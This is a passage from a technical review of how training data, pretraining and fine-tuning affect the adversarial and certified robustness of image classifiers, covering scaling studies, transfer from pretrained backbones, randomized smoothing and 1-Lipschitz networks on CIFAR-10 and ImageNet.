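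Moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points on ImageNet-1k but 2.2 points on the larger dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need more data to reach their potential, an interaction that the additive formula rules out. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Training on the larger dataset also lasted longer. ViT-H trained against a stronger first-stage attack than ViT-L in both comparisons, and on smaller images in the comparison on the larger dataset. Results also vary somewhat between runs. In the paper's preprint, ViT-H was 0.2 points worse than ViT-L on ImageNet-1k instead of 0.2 points better, and the gain from data was 1.1 points instead of 1.4.

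The ranking of architectures changed with scale too. On ImageNet-1k, ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network, beat the transformer ViT-B, 54.2% to 52.5%. When larger versions of both were also trained on 400 million web images, the transformer led, 62.2% to 58.5%. Because the networks and the dataset grew together, this reversal can't be attributed to the data alone.

The largest model, a transformer with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack after training on the billion-image dataset, 11.4 points above the previous record of 59.6%. The two models differ in data, network, training length and method. A smaller ViT-H trained on the same data with the same schedule as the largest model scored 69.8%, so the larger network accounts for only 1.2 of the 11.4 points.

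### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues outperformed the Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with vision transformers, which the scaling law did not cover. Even their smaller ViT-B/2 beat the WideResNet-70-16 with a third as many parameters. The constants A and α were fitted to Wide ResNets, so they should not be used to predict how transformers scale.

Huang and colleagues question whether image quality is the main reason generated images help. They trained classifiers to match the diffusion model's internal representations as well as to classify its images. This raised ViT-B/2 from 71.31% to 72.03% with the same 50 million images. With no generated images, the same technique raised a Wide ResNet-34-10 from 55.27% to 57.71%. Classifiers can evidently learn something useful from a generator's representations without more or better images, and FID doesn't measure that benefit.

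*Double Visual Defense* (2025) extends adversarial training to CLIP, using the same billion-image web dataset as AdvXL. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) studies a different resource, the compute a model uses at inference.

The most direct recent work on scale, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), studies text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. It measures how much compute adversarial training needs to push an attack's success rate below 10%. In its spam-detection case study, the required compute rose more slowly than model size, with an exponent between 0.55 and 0.66 depending on which size was left out of the fit. Each training example takes more compute in a larger model, so larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach the same target. No model reached the target when training used a weaker attack based on random tokens.

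## Pretraining on one dataset and fine-tuning on another

The experiments so far added training images for the same task as the test. Images from other tasks can also help, through standard or adversarial pretraining on a large dataset such as ImageNet. Researchers call the pretrained network a backbone and the later training on the target dataset fine-tuning. Besides adding images, pretraining changes the starting weights, adds a great deal of computation and usually shortens the final stage of training. Each of these changes can affect robust accuracy by itself.

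### Adversarial pretraining on shrunken ImageNet pictures

Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They then adversarially fine-tuned the whole network on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.001. For comparison, they adversarially trained the same network from random weights for 100 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1. Pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

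| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then fine-tuning of all layers | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |
| Adversarial pretraining, then fine-tuning of the last layer | – | 46.6% | – | 26.1% |

Pretraining on the same images gave no substantial robustness when it used no attacks or when it used targeted attacks, which push each image towards a particular wrong class.

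In the last row of the table, only the final layer was trained on CIFAR images. The features below it came entirely from ImageNet, yet the network was slightly more robust than one trained from scratch, so robust features evidently carry over from one dataset to another.

The pretraining pictures didn't have to show the same things as the target dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller Wide ResNet-40-2, and robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points. By contrast, random web pictures gave a negligible gain in the self-training experiment of Carmon and colleagues, probably because self-training assigned every picture to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An ImageNet picture keeps its own label, so the network can learn features from it that are also useful for CIFAR-10.

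### How much of the gain survives a fairer comparison

The network trained from scratch had overfitted badly, with 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on new ones. Five epochs of fine-tuning leave little time for robust overfitting, so the pretrained network largely avoided it. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report an early-stopped baseline, but the experiments described earlier provide rough substitutes.

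| Baseline without pretraining | Baseline | With pretraining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original baseline, PGD | 45.8% | 57.4% | 11.6 |
| CIFAR-10, early-stopped network of Carmon and colleagues, PGD | 54.1% | 57.4% | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10, early-stopped network of Gowal and colleagues, AutoAttack or similar | 50.8% | 54.9% | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-100, original baseline, PGD | 24.3% | 33.5% | 9.2 |
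| CIFAR-100, early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues | 28.1% | 33.5% | 5.4 |

On CIFAR-10, about a third of the gain remains when measured against the substitute baselines. These baselines use the same architecture, a Wide ResNet-28-10, but come from other laboratories with better-tuned training settings, so the comparison may understate what pretraining adds. The CIFAR-100 comparison is less controlled because the architectures differ too.

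The pretrained network also processed far more attacked images in total, but the extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the remaining 3 or 4 points. Longer training on CIFAR-10 would only have increased overfitting, so the extra computation helped only because it was used on new images.

### A better start without new images

A pretrained network might do better because adversarial training works better from good weights than from random ones. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, separated this effect from that of data by taking classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k without attacks and training them adversarially on the same images for 50 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255.

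| Network | Random start | Ordinary ImageNet-1k start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 4.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 7.2 |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 7.3 |

Versions of these networks with a convolutional first stage gained 4.6, 8.3 and 9.9 points. Standard pretraining can therefore improve robustness considerably without any new images. Singh and colleagues attribute the gain to easier optimisation, because adversarial training on ImageNet sometimes fails outright and a network that already classifies clean images well gets through the first epochs more easily.

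The clean start also made it possible to train ConvNeXt with heavy data augmentation, which distorts and blends the training images. This training had failed from random weights, but from a clean start the augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's robust accuracy by another 4.9 points. However, the clean start adds a whole run of ordinary training, and a network trained adversarially from random weights for much longer than 50 epochs might have caught up.

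Singh and colleagues tested whether clean pretraining on more data improves robustness further, using backbones trained on the larger ImageNet-21k before ImageNet-1k. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs of adversarial training, by −0.3 after 300 epochs, and by −0.4 for ViT-B after 50. These differences are indistinguishable from zero, because testing on 5,000 images gives each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 points.

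Wang and colleagues gained 1.4 points when they added ImageNet-21k to adversarial training itself. They used a different network and training recipe, so the contrast is only suggestive, but extra images also helped in the CIFAR experiments when the network trained on attacked versions of them.

### What fine-tuning keeps and what it erases

*Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarially pretrained ImageNet-1k backbones under six fine-tuning methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and linear probing updates only the last layer. The other four train a small number of existing or added parameters and freeze the rest. All six used adversarial training at ε = 8/255. The backbones were ViT-B and Swin-B, a transformer that limits attention to local windows, and the target datasets were CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256.

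The adversarially pretrained backbone was more robust than the ordinary one in all 24 combinations. With the ordinary backbone, none of the five methods that freeze most of the network reached 20% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, and linear probing stayed below 5% on both datasets. Full fine-tuning was the best method for the ordinary backbone, presumably because only it can rebuild fragile features throughout the network.

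Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP as a backbone, to see whether ordinary pretraining on a much larger dataset could replace adversarial pretraining. After fine-tuning, CLIP was no more robust than the backbone with ordinary ImageNet-1k pretraining, and far less robust than the adversarially pretrained one.

To find out where a fine-tuned network's robustness comes from, they then fine-tuned the same adversarially pretrained backbone once with attacks and once without. Any robustness left after fine-tuning without attacks must have come from pretraining. On Caltech-256, attacks during fine-tuning accounted for 13% of the final robust accuracy with linear probing, but for 99% with full fine-tuning of Swin-B. Full fine-tuning without attacks had erased nearly all the robustness from pretraining.

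Pretraining may have contributed more than 1% of the robustness after full adversarial fine-tuning, since the same procedure gave worse results when it started from an ordinary backbone. Adversarial fine-tuning may preserve robust features that ordinary fine-tuning would have destroyed, and the subtraction counts those features as newly learned.

Inherited robustness also depends on the attack used in pretraining. The backbone was pretrained against attacks at ε = 4/255. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, linear probing reached 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, more than any of the five other methods that started with a random last layer. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 30.9%, lower than four of those five.

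Even the last layer's starting weights can affect robustness after fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues proposed setting them by adversarial linear probing before fine-tuning the whole network. With the same Swin-B backbone and images, this raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0% across five datasets. Most of the increase came from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 42.5% to 73.5%. The other four datasets gained 3.1 points on average.

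The Stanford Dogs result should be treated with some caution. The final network has exactly the same clean and robust accuracy as linear probing alone, which suggests that early stopping kept the network as it was before full fine-tuning. The dataset's photographs also come from ImageNet, so the backbone had probably already been trained on many of them.

The method requires two rounds of adversarial training, but one-step attacks work nearly as well as PGD in both. According to *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), using PGD in both rounds instead of a one-step attack raised robust accuracy by 0.08 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255, and took 4.2 times as long.

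### Forty backbones on six small datasets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests many more combinations. It fine-tunes 40 backbones with two losses and three procedures on six datasets, for a total of 1,440 runs. The backbones have 5 to 90 million parameters and cover 19 architectures. The target datasets are small, ranging from 1,020 training images (flowers) to 6,922 (cars).

One of the two losses is that of ordinary adversarial training, the cross-entropy on attacked images. The other is TRADES, which has separate terms for accuracy and stability:

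$$L_{\text{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the network's predicted probabilities on the attacked image x′ differ from those on x. The study sets β, the weight of the second term, to 1. If there are two classes and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, the first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the second is 0.23, for a total of 0.33. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the attacked image, so its loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51.

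Every run trained its model against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 4/255. The tests measured accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Adding up the five accuracies on all six datasets gives a score out of 30, so one point equals 3.3 percentage points of average accuracy. Because the score includes clean and corrupted images, it doesn't measure adversarial robustness alone.

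Four of the architectures have three versions with ordinary supervised pretraining: on ImageNet-1k, on ImageNet-22k (another name for the full ImageNet-21k collection), and on ImageNet-22k followed by ImageNet-1k. These versions can be compared with the architecture, loss and fine-tuning procedure held constant. The scores below are for full fine-tuning over 50 epochs.

| Architecture | Loss | 1k | 22k | 22k, then 1k |
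|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | TRADES | 15.60 | 15.07 | 16.49 |
| ConvNeXt-tiny | Adversarial training | 14.19 | 13.12 | 8.97 |
| ConvNeXt-base | TRADES | 16.42 | 19.79 | 17.02 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Adversarial training | 14.39 | 15.99 | 15.13 |
| ViT-small | TRADES | 9.14 | 8.26 | 8.69 |
| ViT-small | Adversarial training | 2.74 | 6.48 | 6.10 |
| ViT-base | TRADES | 12.50 | 9.20 | 7.77 |
| ViT-base | Adversarial training | 11.31 | 8.74 | 7.51 |

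With either loss, ConvNeXt-tiny scores slightly worse when trained on ImageNet-22k alone than on ImageNet-1k alone. Training on both datasets gives it its best score with TRADES but its worst with the other loss. ImageNet-22k helps ConvNeXt-base a good deal and hurts ViT-base about as much. Across all eight rows, replacing ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-22k changes the average score by only 0.04 points. A study of only ConvNeXt-base or only ViT-base would have found a clear gain or a clear loss, depending on the model.

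Two features of the study's design make individual results unreliable. The backbones are public models trained by other teams, so they may differ in pretraining recipe as well as data. The study also gave each configuration 140 minutes to search for good settings, which allows fewer trials for a large network than for a small one. ConvNeXt-tiny's fall from 16.49 to 8.97 when only the loss changes looks more like a failed run than a property of the data.

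The pretraining method matters at least as much as the number of images. Five of the architectures have both an ordinary and an adversarially pretrained ImageNet-1k version.

| Architecture | TRADES, ordinary start | TRADES, adversarial start | Adversarial training, ordinary start | Adversarial training, adversarial start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.87 | 9.83 | 7.89 | 11.79 |
| DeiT-small | 6.86 | 13.21 | 8.40 | 11.17 |
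| ConvNeXt-tiny | 15.60 | 14.71 | 14.19 | 10.63 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 16.42 | 16.63 | 14.39 | 13.77 |
| ViT-base | 12.50 | 9.28 | 11.31 | 7.74 |

After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, adversarial pretraining does better in five of these ten comparisons and worse in the other five. It helps ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-small with either loss function, and hurts ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-base with either.

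Self-supervised pretraining, which uses no labels, gives another comparison on the same ImageNet-1k images. With TRADES, a ViT-base pretrained with labels scored 12.50, one pretrained to reconstruct hidden patches scored 10.92, and one pretrained with DINO, which teaches a network to give matching outputs for different crops of a picture, scored 5.33. The best and worst differ by about 24 percentage points in average accuracy, with the same images and architecture.

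Adversarial pretraining did much better when fine-tuning was limited. The study ranked all 80 combinations of backbone and loss on each dataset and test, then added up the ranks. Adversarially pretrained backbones took the top four places with five epochs of full fine-tuning and the top eight with linear probing, but the best of them came ninth with 50 epochs of full fine-tuning.

Five epochs of fine-tuning meant only about 5 weight updates on the flowers and 35 on the cars, because the batch size was 1,042 images. Limited fine-tuning gave poor results whichever pretrained network it started from. The best total score was 7.73 after five epochs and 9.13 with linear probing, compared with 19.79 after 50 epochs. Ranks can also be misleading when most networks fail. EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, ranked ninth and tenth under linear probing with average accuracies of about 3%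 and 2%.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also recommends fine-tuning an adversarially pretrained backbone with a different loss from the one used to pretrain it. On five of the six datasets, the best run from such a backbone used a different loss for fine-tuning. But all five backbones were pretrained with ordinary adversarial training, so switching always meant changing to TRADES. Since TRADES was the better loss overall, these results can't show that switching itself helps.

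### Why ordinary backbones sometimes fail

In several of these studies, fine-tuning from an ordinary backbone came close to failing. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, traced this to the first epochs. In ordinary fine-tuning, a pretrained network begins to learn the new task almost at once. But under attacks with ε = 4/255, validation accuracy didn't pass 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on a car dataset and after epoch 30 on an aircraft dataset. Longer delays were associated with worse final networks, with a correlation above 90%.

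Their remedy is to raise ε steadily during fine-tuning, starting without attacks and using full-strength attacks in the last epochs. The next table gives robust accuracy at ε = 4/255, averaged here over their five datasets.

| Backbone | Fixed ε | Rising ε |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.0% | 20.1% |
| ViT | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| Swin | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 37.6% | 45.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 5.7% | 39.1% |
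| CLIP ConvNeXt | 14.4% | 49.1% |

The CLIP backbones look much worse than their counterparts without CLIP when ε is fixed during fine-tuning, but they look better when ε rises, and CLIP ConvNeXt becomes the best of the six. Its robust accuracy on the cars dataset goes from 1.6% to 74.1%. Changing only how ε is set during fine-tuning would thus reverse the conclusion about web-scale pretraining, even with the same networks and pretraining data.

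This casts doubt on Hua and colleagues' finding that CLIP offers no advantage, because they fine-tuned with a fixed ε of 8/255. The results of *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also cast doubt on it. With TRADES, a ConvNeXt-base pretrained with the CLIP method on about two billion captioned web images scored 19.40, compared with 16.42 for the ImageNet-1k version. The clean-image term in TRADES and a rising ε may both help by letting the network learn the task before it learns to resist attacks, though neither study tested this.

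The schedule lowers robust accuracy on some datasets. On Stanford Dogs, it lowered the robust accuracy of the four backbones without CLIP by about 3 to 5 points while raising their clean accuracy by 9 to 14. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore also report accuracy averaged over values of ε from zero to the target. With a target of 4/255, the schedule improved this average for every backbone on every dataset.

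Other work on self-supervised encoders assumes a weaker attacker, who knows the public backbone but not the downstream task. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, cite an earlier fine-tuning method that raised accuracy under such attacks from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. They avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy by combining two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean images. Using three encoders instead of one changes the architecture, so their gains provide little evidence about the effect of pretraining data.

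### When each kind of pretraining helps

Ordinary pretraining helps when the adversarial training that follows updates the whole network, runs for long enough, and uses a recipe that doesn't block early learning. It seems to help mainly by providing a better starting point. Using more pretraining images has no consistent effect. It didn't help on ImageNet, and on the six small datasets it helped some architectures and hurt others.

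Even with a good fine-tuning recipe, starting from an adversarially pretrained backbone may still give better robustness. Hua and colleagues and Ngnawé and colleagues both fully fine-tuned Swin models at ε = 8/255 on three of the same datasets. With an adversarially pretrained backbone, robust accuracy was 49.1% on Caltech-256, 31.6% on a bird dataset and 24.8% on Stanford Dogs. With an ordinary backbone and an ε that rose during fine-tuning, it was 38.7%, 21.1% and 8.7%. The two teams used different training settings, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

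When fine-tuning can change only the last layer or a few parameters, only adversarial pretraining has given substantial robustness, because the frozen features have to be robust already. Kumano proved a similar result for in-context learning, where the weights don't change.

Neither kind of pretraining helps much if fine-tuning updates every weight without adversarial examples, because that erases the robustness gained in pretraining. Pretraining also matters less when the target task has plenty of images. After adversarial pretraining on ImageNet, a Wide ResNet, a Swin-B and two ConvNeXts reached between 54.9% and 58.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench, Hua and colleagues and Singh and colleagues. A Wide ResNet-28-10 trained from random weights reached 58.4% with 500,000 extra photographs, and a larger one reached 70.7% with 50 million generated images. None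 of these pretraining experiments also used millions of generated images, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

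## Experiments on certified robustness

The experiments so far measured robustness with attacks, so part of a gain from extra data could come from attacks failing to find adversarial examples that exist. A certificate removes this doubt because it covers every allowed change to the input. Researchers have tested the effect of extra data on two kinds of certified classifier, randomized smoothing and 1-Lipschitz networks, mostly under the ℓ2 norm.

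### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it, runs f on many such noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change of Euclidean length below R can alter the answer of g:

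$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the base classifier labels 90% of noisy copies "cat" and the other 10% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, and R is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. If the split were 99% to 1%, R would be 0.58.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a short proof that moving the image by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ for each class. In the example, the value for "cat" can fall by at most 4 per unit of distance while the value for "dog" can rise by at most 4. The gap of 2.56 therefore can't close before the image has moved 0.32.

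Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Salman and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying an image that isn't robust. Even if the network gives the same answer for every copy, 100,000 copies are only enough to show that p_A is at least about 0.99993, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ. The largest possible radius is 0.46 with σ = 0.12 and 0.95 with σ = 0.25. Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify, so the best network for one radius is usually not the best for another.

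### Training against attacks on the vote

Ordinary adversarial training protects the base classifier, but the certificate depends on the vote over noisy copies. Salman and colleagues therefore attacked the smoothed classifier itself. Their attack uses PGD to look for an image x′ within distance ε of the original that maximises

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}F(x'+\delta_i)_y\Big)$$

where the δᵢ are m samples of noise and F(·)_y is the probability that the base network assigns to the correct class.

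The attack averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Averaging the losses of the separate copies instead works badly. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of two copies, the average loss is 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the average probability is still 0.5, but the average loss is 1.20. An attacker who maximises average loss therefore gains by further lowering the correct class's probability on a copy that is already misclassified, which does not change the vote.

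Salman and colleagues trained on attacked images, adding to each the same noise samples they had used to compute the attack. Without extra data, this raised the best certified accuracy of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 to 73%, from 61% when Cohen and colleagues trained with noise but no attacks.

### Extra images for smoothed classifiers

They then tried adding data in two ways. They used adversarial pretraining on downsampled ImageNet images, following Hendrycks and colleagues, and self-training on the 500,000 web images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at five radii.

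| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 61% | 43% | 22% | 10% | 4% |
| Attacks on the smoothed classifier | 73% | 58% | 38% | 24% | 16% |
| The same, with ImageNet pretraining | 80% | 62% | 38% | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with unlabelled images | 80% | 63% | 40% | 25% | 17% |
| The same, with both | 81% | 63% | 37% | 25% | 16% |

Each source added 7 points at radius 0.25, but the two together added only 8, so their benefits seem to largely overlap. At radius 1.0 and beyond, extra data made almost no difference, probably because more training images can't restore detail that the noise has hidden. Certifying a radius of 2.25 requires noise with σ of at least 0.6, and Salman and colleagues used 1.0, which is as large as the whole range of pixel values. Their best networks at this radius correctly classified only 41% to 44% of unmodified images.

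All the networks in the table have the same architecture, but Salman and colleagues tuned them differently. Each figure is the highest test score among many trained networks, picked separately for each radius. For the networks without extra data, they searched over at least 160 networks, using two attack methods and training for 150 epochs. They fine-tuned the pretrained networks for 30 epochs with only one attack method, trying up to 320 combinations of settings. For self-training, they ran a separate search that included the weight given to the unlabelled images.

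Taking the best of more runs raises the score by chance, so differences of one or two points at large radii mean little. The choice of settings mattered about as much as the data. Among networks trained without extra images at σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.25, changing only the attack method, the number of attack steps and the number of noise samples moved certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 65% to over 70%. The 7-point gain is probably real, since the baseline also had a wide search, but its exact size is uncertain.

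These certificates are also weak compared with the results in earlier sections. An ℓ∞ attack at ε = 8/255 changes a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the column for radius 1.75 covers it. The best certified accuracy in that column is 25%, whereas adversarially trained networks score above 70% under actual ℓ∞ attacks of this size.

### Adding a pretrained denoiser

Smoothing works with any base classifier, including one built from several networks. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained image classifier. The diffusion model removes most of the noise from each copy, and the classifier labels the denoised image. The pair counts as one base classifier, so the formula for R applies unchanged.

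The design improves certified accuracy without any adversarial training, but it changes data and architecture together, so the contribution of data can't be measured separately. Compared with a single network trained on noisy images, it adds a second network, usually replaces the classifier with a stronger one, and brings in the images used to train each part.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than its input does, measured in Euclidean distance. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin M, no input change shorter than M/√2 can change the predicted class, so M/√2 is a certified radius. With scores of 1.3 and 0.9, the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.28. Most studies use a radius of 36/255, or 0.14, for which a margin of 0.2 is enough. Computing the certificate is deterministic and takes one run of the network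 instead of 100,000.

Designers make a network 1-Lipschitz by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, because a chain of 1-Lipschitz functions is itself 1-Lipschitz. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix, the matrix must not stretch any vector. Without this constraint, a large margin provides little protection. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2 that falls to zero within a distance of 0.07. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24.

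### Doubling the data in a 1-Lipschitz network

Prach and Lampert, whose "No Free Robustness" theorem appeared earlier, used these networks to measure the effect of data on real images. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the dataset raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 5 points.

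Repeating the experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-100 gave results that together suggest certified accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as the training set grows. It stays near chance with very few images, then rises in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size, and flattens as it nears 100%. CIFAR-100 shows the flat start and MNIST the flat end.

One explanation they offer for the logarithm is that the classifier's answer on a test image may depend only on the k training images nearest to it. The nth image added to the training set is among those k with probability k/n. Doubling the training set from n to 2n images therefore changes the set of neighbours about 0.7k times on average, whatever n is, which gives the classifier the same number of chances to improve each time. This mechanism alone wouldn't make CIFAR-10 easy, since by their estimate it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the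 nearest neighbour within a distance of about 1.

In a separate experiment, training for longer on a fixed dataset raised certified accuracy, but by much less than adding data did, and the curves flattened. The small datasets in the first experiment had many more epochs, and this result answers the objection that overfitting from such long training exaggerated the benefit of more data.

### Why robust classification of CIFAR-10 is harder

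To find out which features a robust network can use, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions in the 3,072-dimensional pixel space, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They removed some of the components and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the rest.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz, certified on test images |
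|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

The last 2,560 components contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network reaches 85% accuracy with them alone. A robust network can't use them, because a small attack can overwrite them. The first 16 vary a great deal but are little help in classifying a new image. Most of what a robust network learns must therefore come from components 17 to 512. Removing them cuts its certified accuracy from 62% to 35%, while the ordinary network still reaches 86%.

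CIFAR-10 resembles the "No Free Robustness" construction in this respect, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves with every doubling of the training data, while in the construction it stays near chance.

### Is data the main factor?

Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of training data is the main factor in robust performance. Besides the doubling experiment, they have three arguments that the architecture isn't to blame:

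- The convolutional and fully connected networks had very similar certified accuracy when trained for long enough, although convolution helps ordinary classifiers a great deal.
- Trained for 3,000 epochs without augmentation, a fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1. Its accuracy on test images was much lower.
- The same 1-Lipschitz architecture could reach either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 61.7% certified accuracy with 76.8% clean accuracy, depending only on the loss function.

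The second argument shows that these networks are large enough to fit 50,000 images robustly, but it leaves open whether another architecture would generalise better from the same images. A thresholding step improved generalisation in the Bernoulli model. On CIFAR-10, a newer 1-Lipschitz network, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), reached 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 using only the original images. That is about 11 points above Prach and Lampert's networks, or about as much as they would gain from two doublings of the data, although the loss function and training recipe also differ.

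Prach and Lampert's results with more data also qualify their conclusion. They added up to a million generated images to the training set and trained for 3,000 epochs at every training-set size, so computation grew along with the data. Even so, the gains eventually faded for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size, while smoothed classifiers kept improving. At 5 points per doubling, twenty times as much data would raise 62% to about 84%, but the best 1-Lipschitz result they cite with a million generated images is 78.1%, from a carefully designed network with its own training set-up. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain the smaller gains.

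Data was therefore the main limit for these networks at up to 50,000 images. Beyond that, network size also matters, as Prach and Lampert expected.

### Generated images and certificates

The 78.1% result comes from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), which used a million generated images. According to Prach and Lampert, a model trained on 940 million images had filtered them. Information from outside CIFAR-10 may have entered through this filter, so the gain may not come only from generating more images from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

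*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points across four architectures from adding generated images to the training data. Its best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 were 69.05% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 41.78% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The gains were largest for networks with a wide gap between training and test accuracy. Adding 1 million generated images nearly closed this gap, as did adding 5 or 10 million.

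This helps to explain why the benefit of data fades. Once a network does about as well on new images as on its training images, adding more helps little, and further progress requires a network that fits the training set better. The same experiments also removed dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, and changed the learning-rate schedule once generated images had made overfitting rare. Longer training helped most when combined with generated images. Some of the reported gain therefore comes from these changes to training, although some of them would probably not have worked without the extra data.

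Hu and colleagues collected results for the same networks trained with and without generated images. The table shows the networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Parameters | 36/255, without | 36/255, with | 108/255, without | 108/255, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83 million | 69.8% | 78.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 70.6% | 78.3% | 42.5% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 73.2% | 79.2% | 43.3% | 54.9% |

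Generated images added 6 to 8 points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 11 to 12 at the larger one. They improved clean accuracy much less, by 3.2 points for LipNeXt. The larger radius is only 0.42, so these gains don't contradict the smoothing results, where the gains disappeared at radii of 1.0 and above.

Older results show how easily such comparisons go wrong. A network built from Cayley layers, one of several kinds of 1-Lipschitz layer, reached 61.4% in its original paper without generated images, while a later Cayley network reached 77.7% with them. This 16-point difference is about twice the gain in the table because the later network was also more than three times as large and benefited from newer training methods. Across six kinds of layer, the original papers' results without generated images ranged from 61.4% to 70.6%. Results for later networks of more similar size,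 all with generated images, ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Much of the apparent difference between architectures probably came from size and training.

### Larger certified networks need more data

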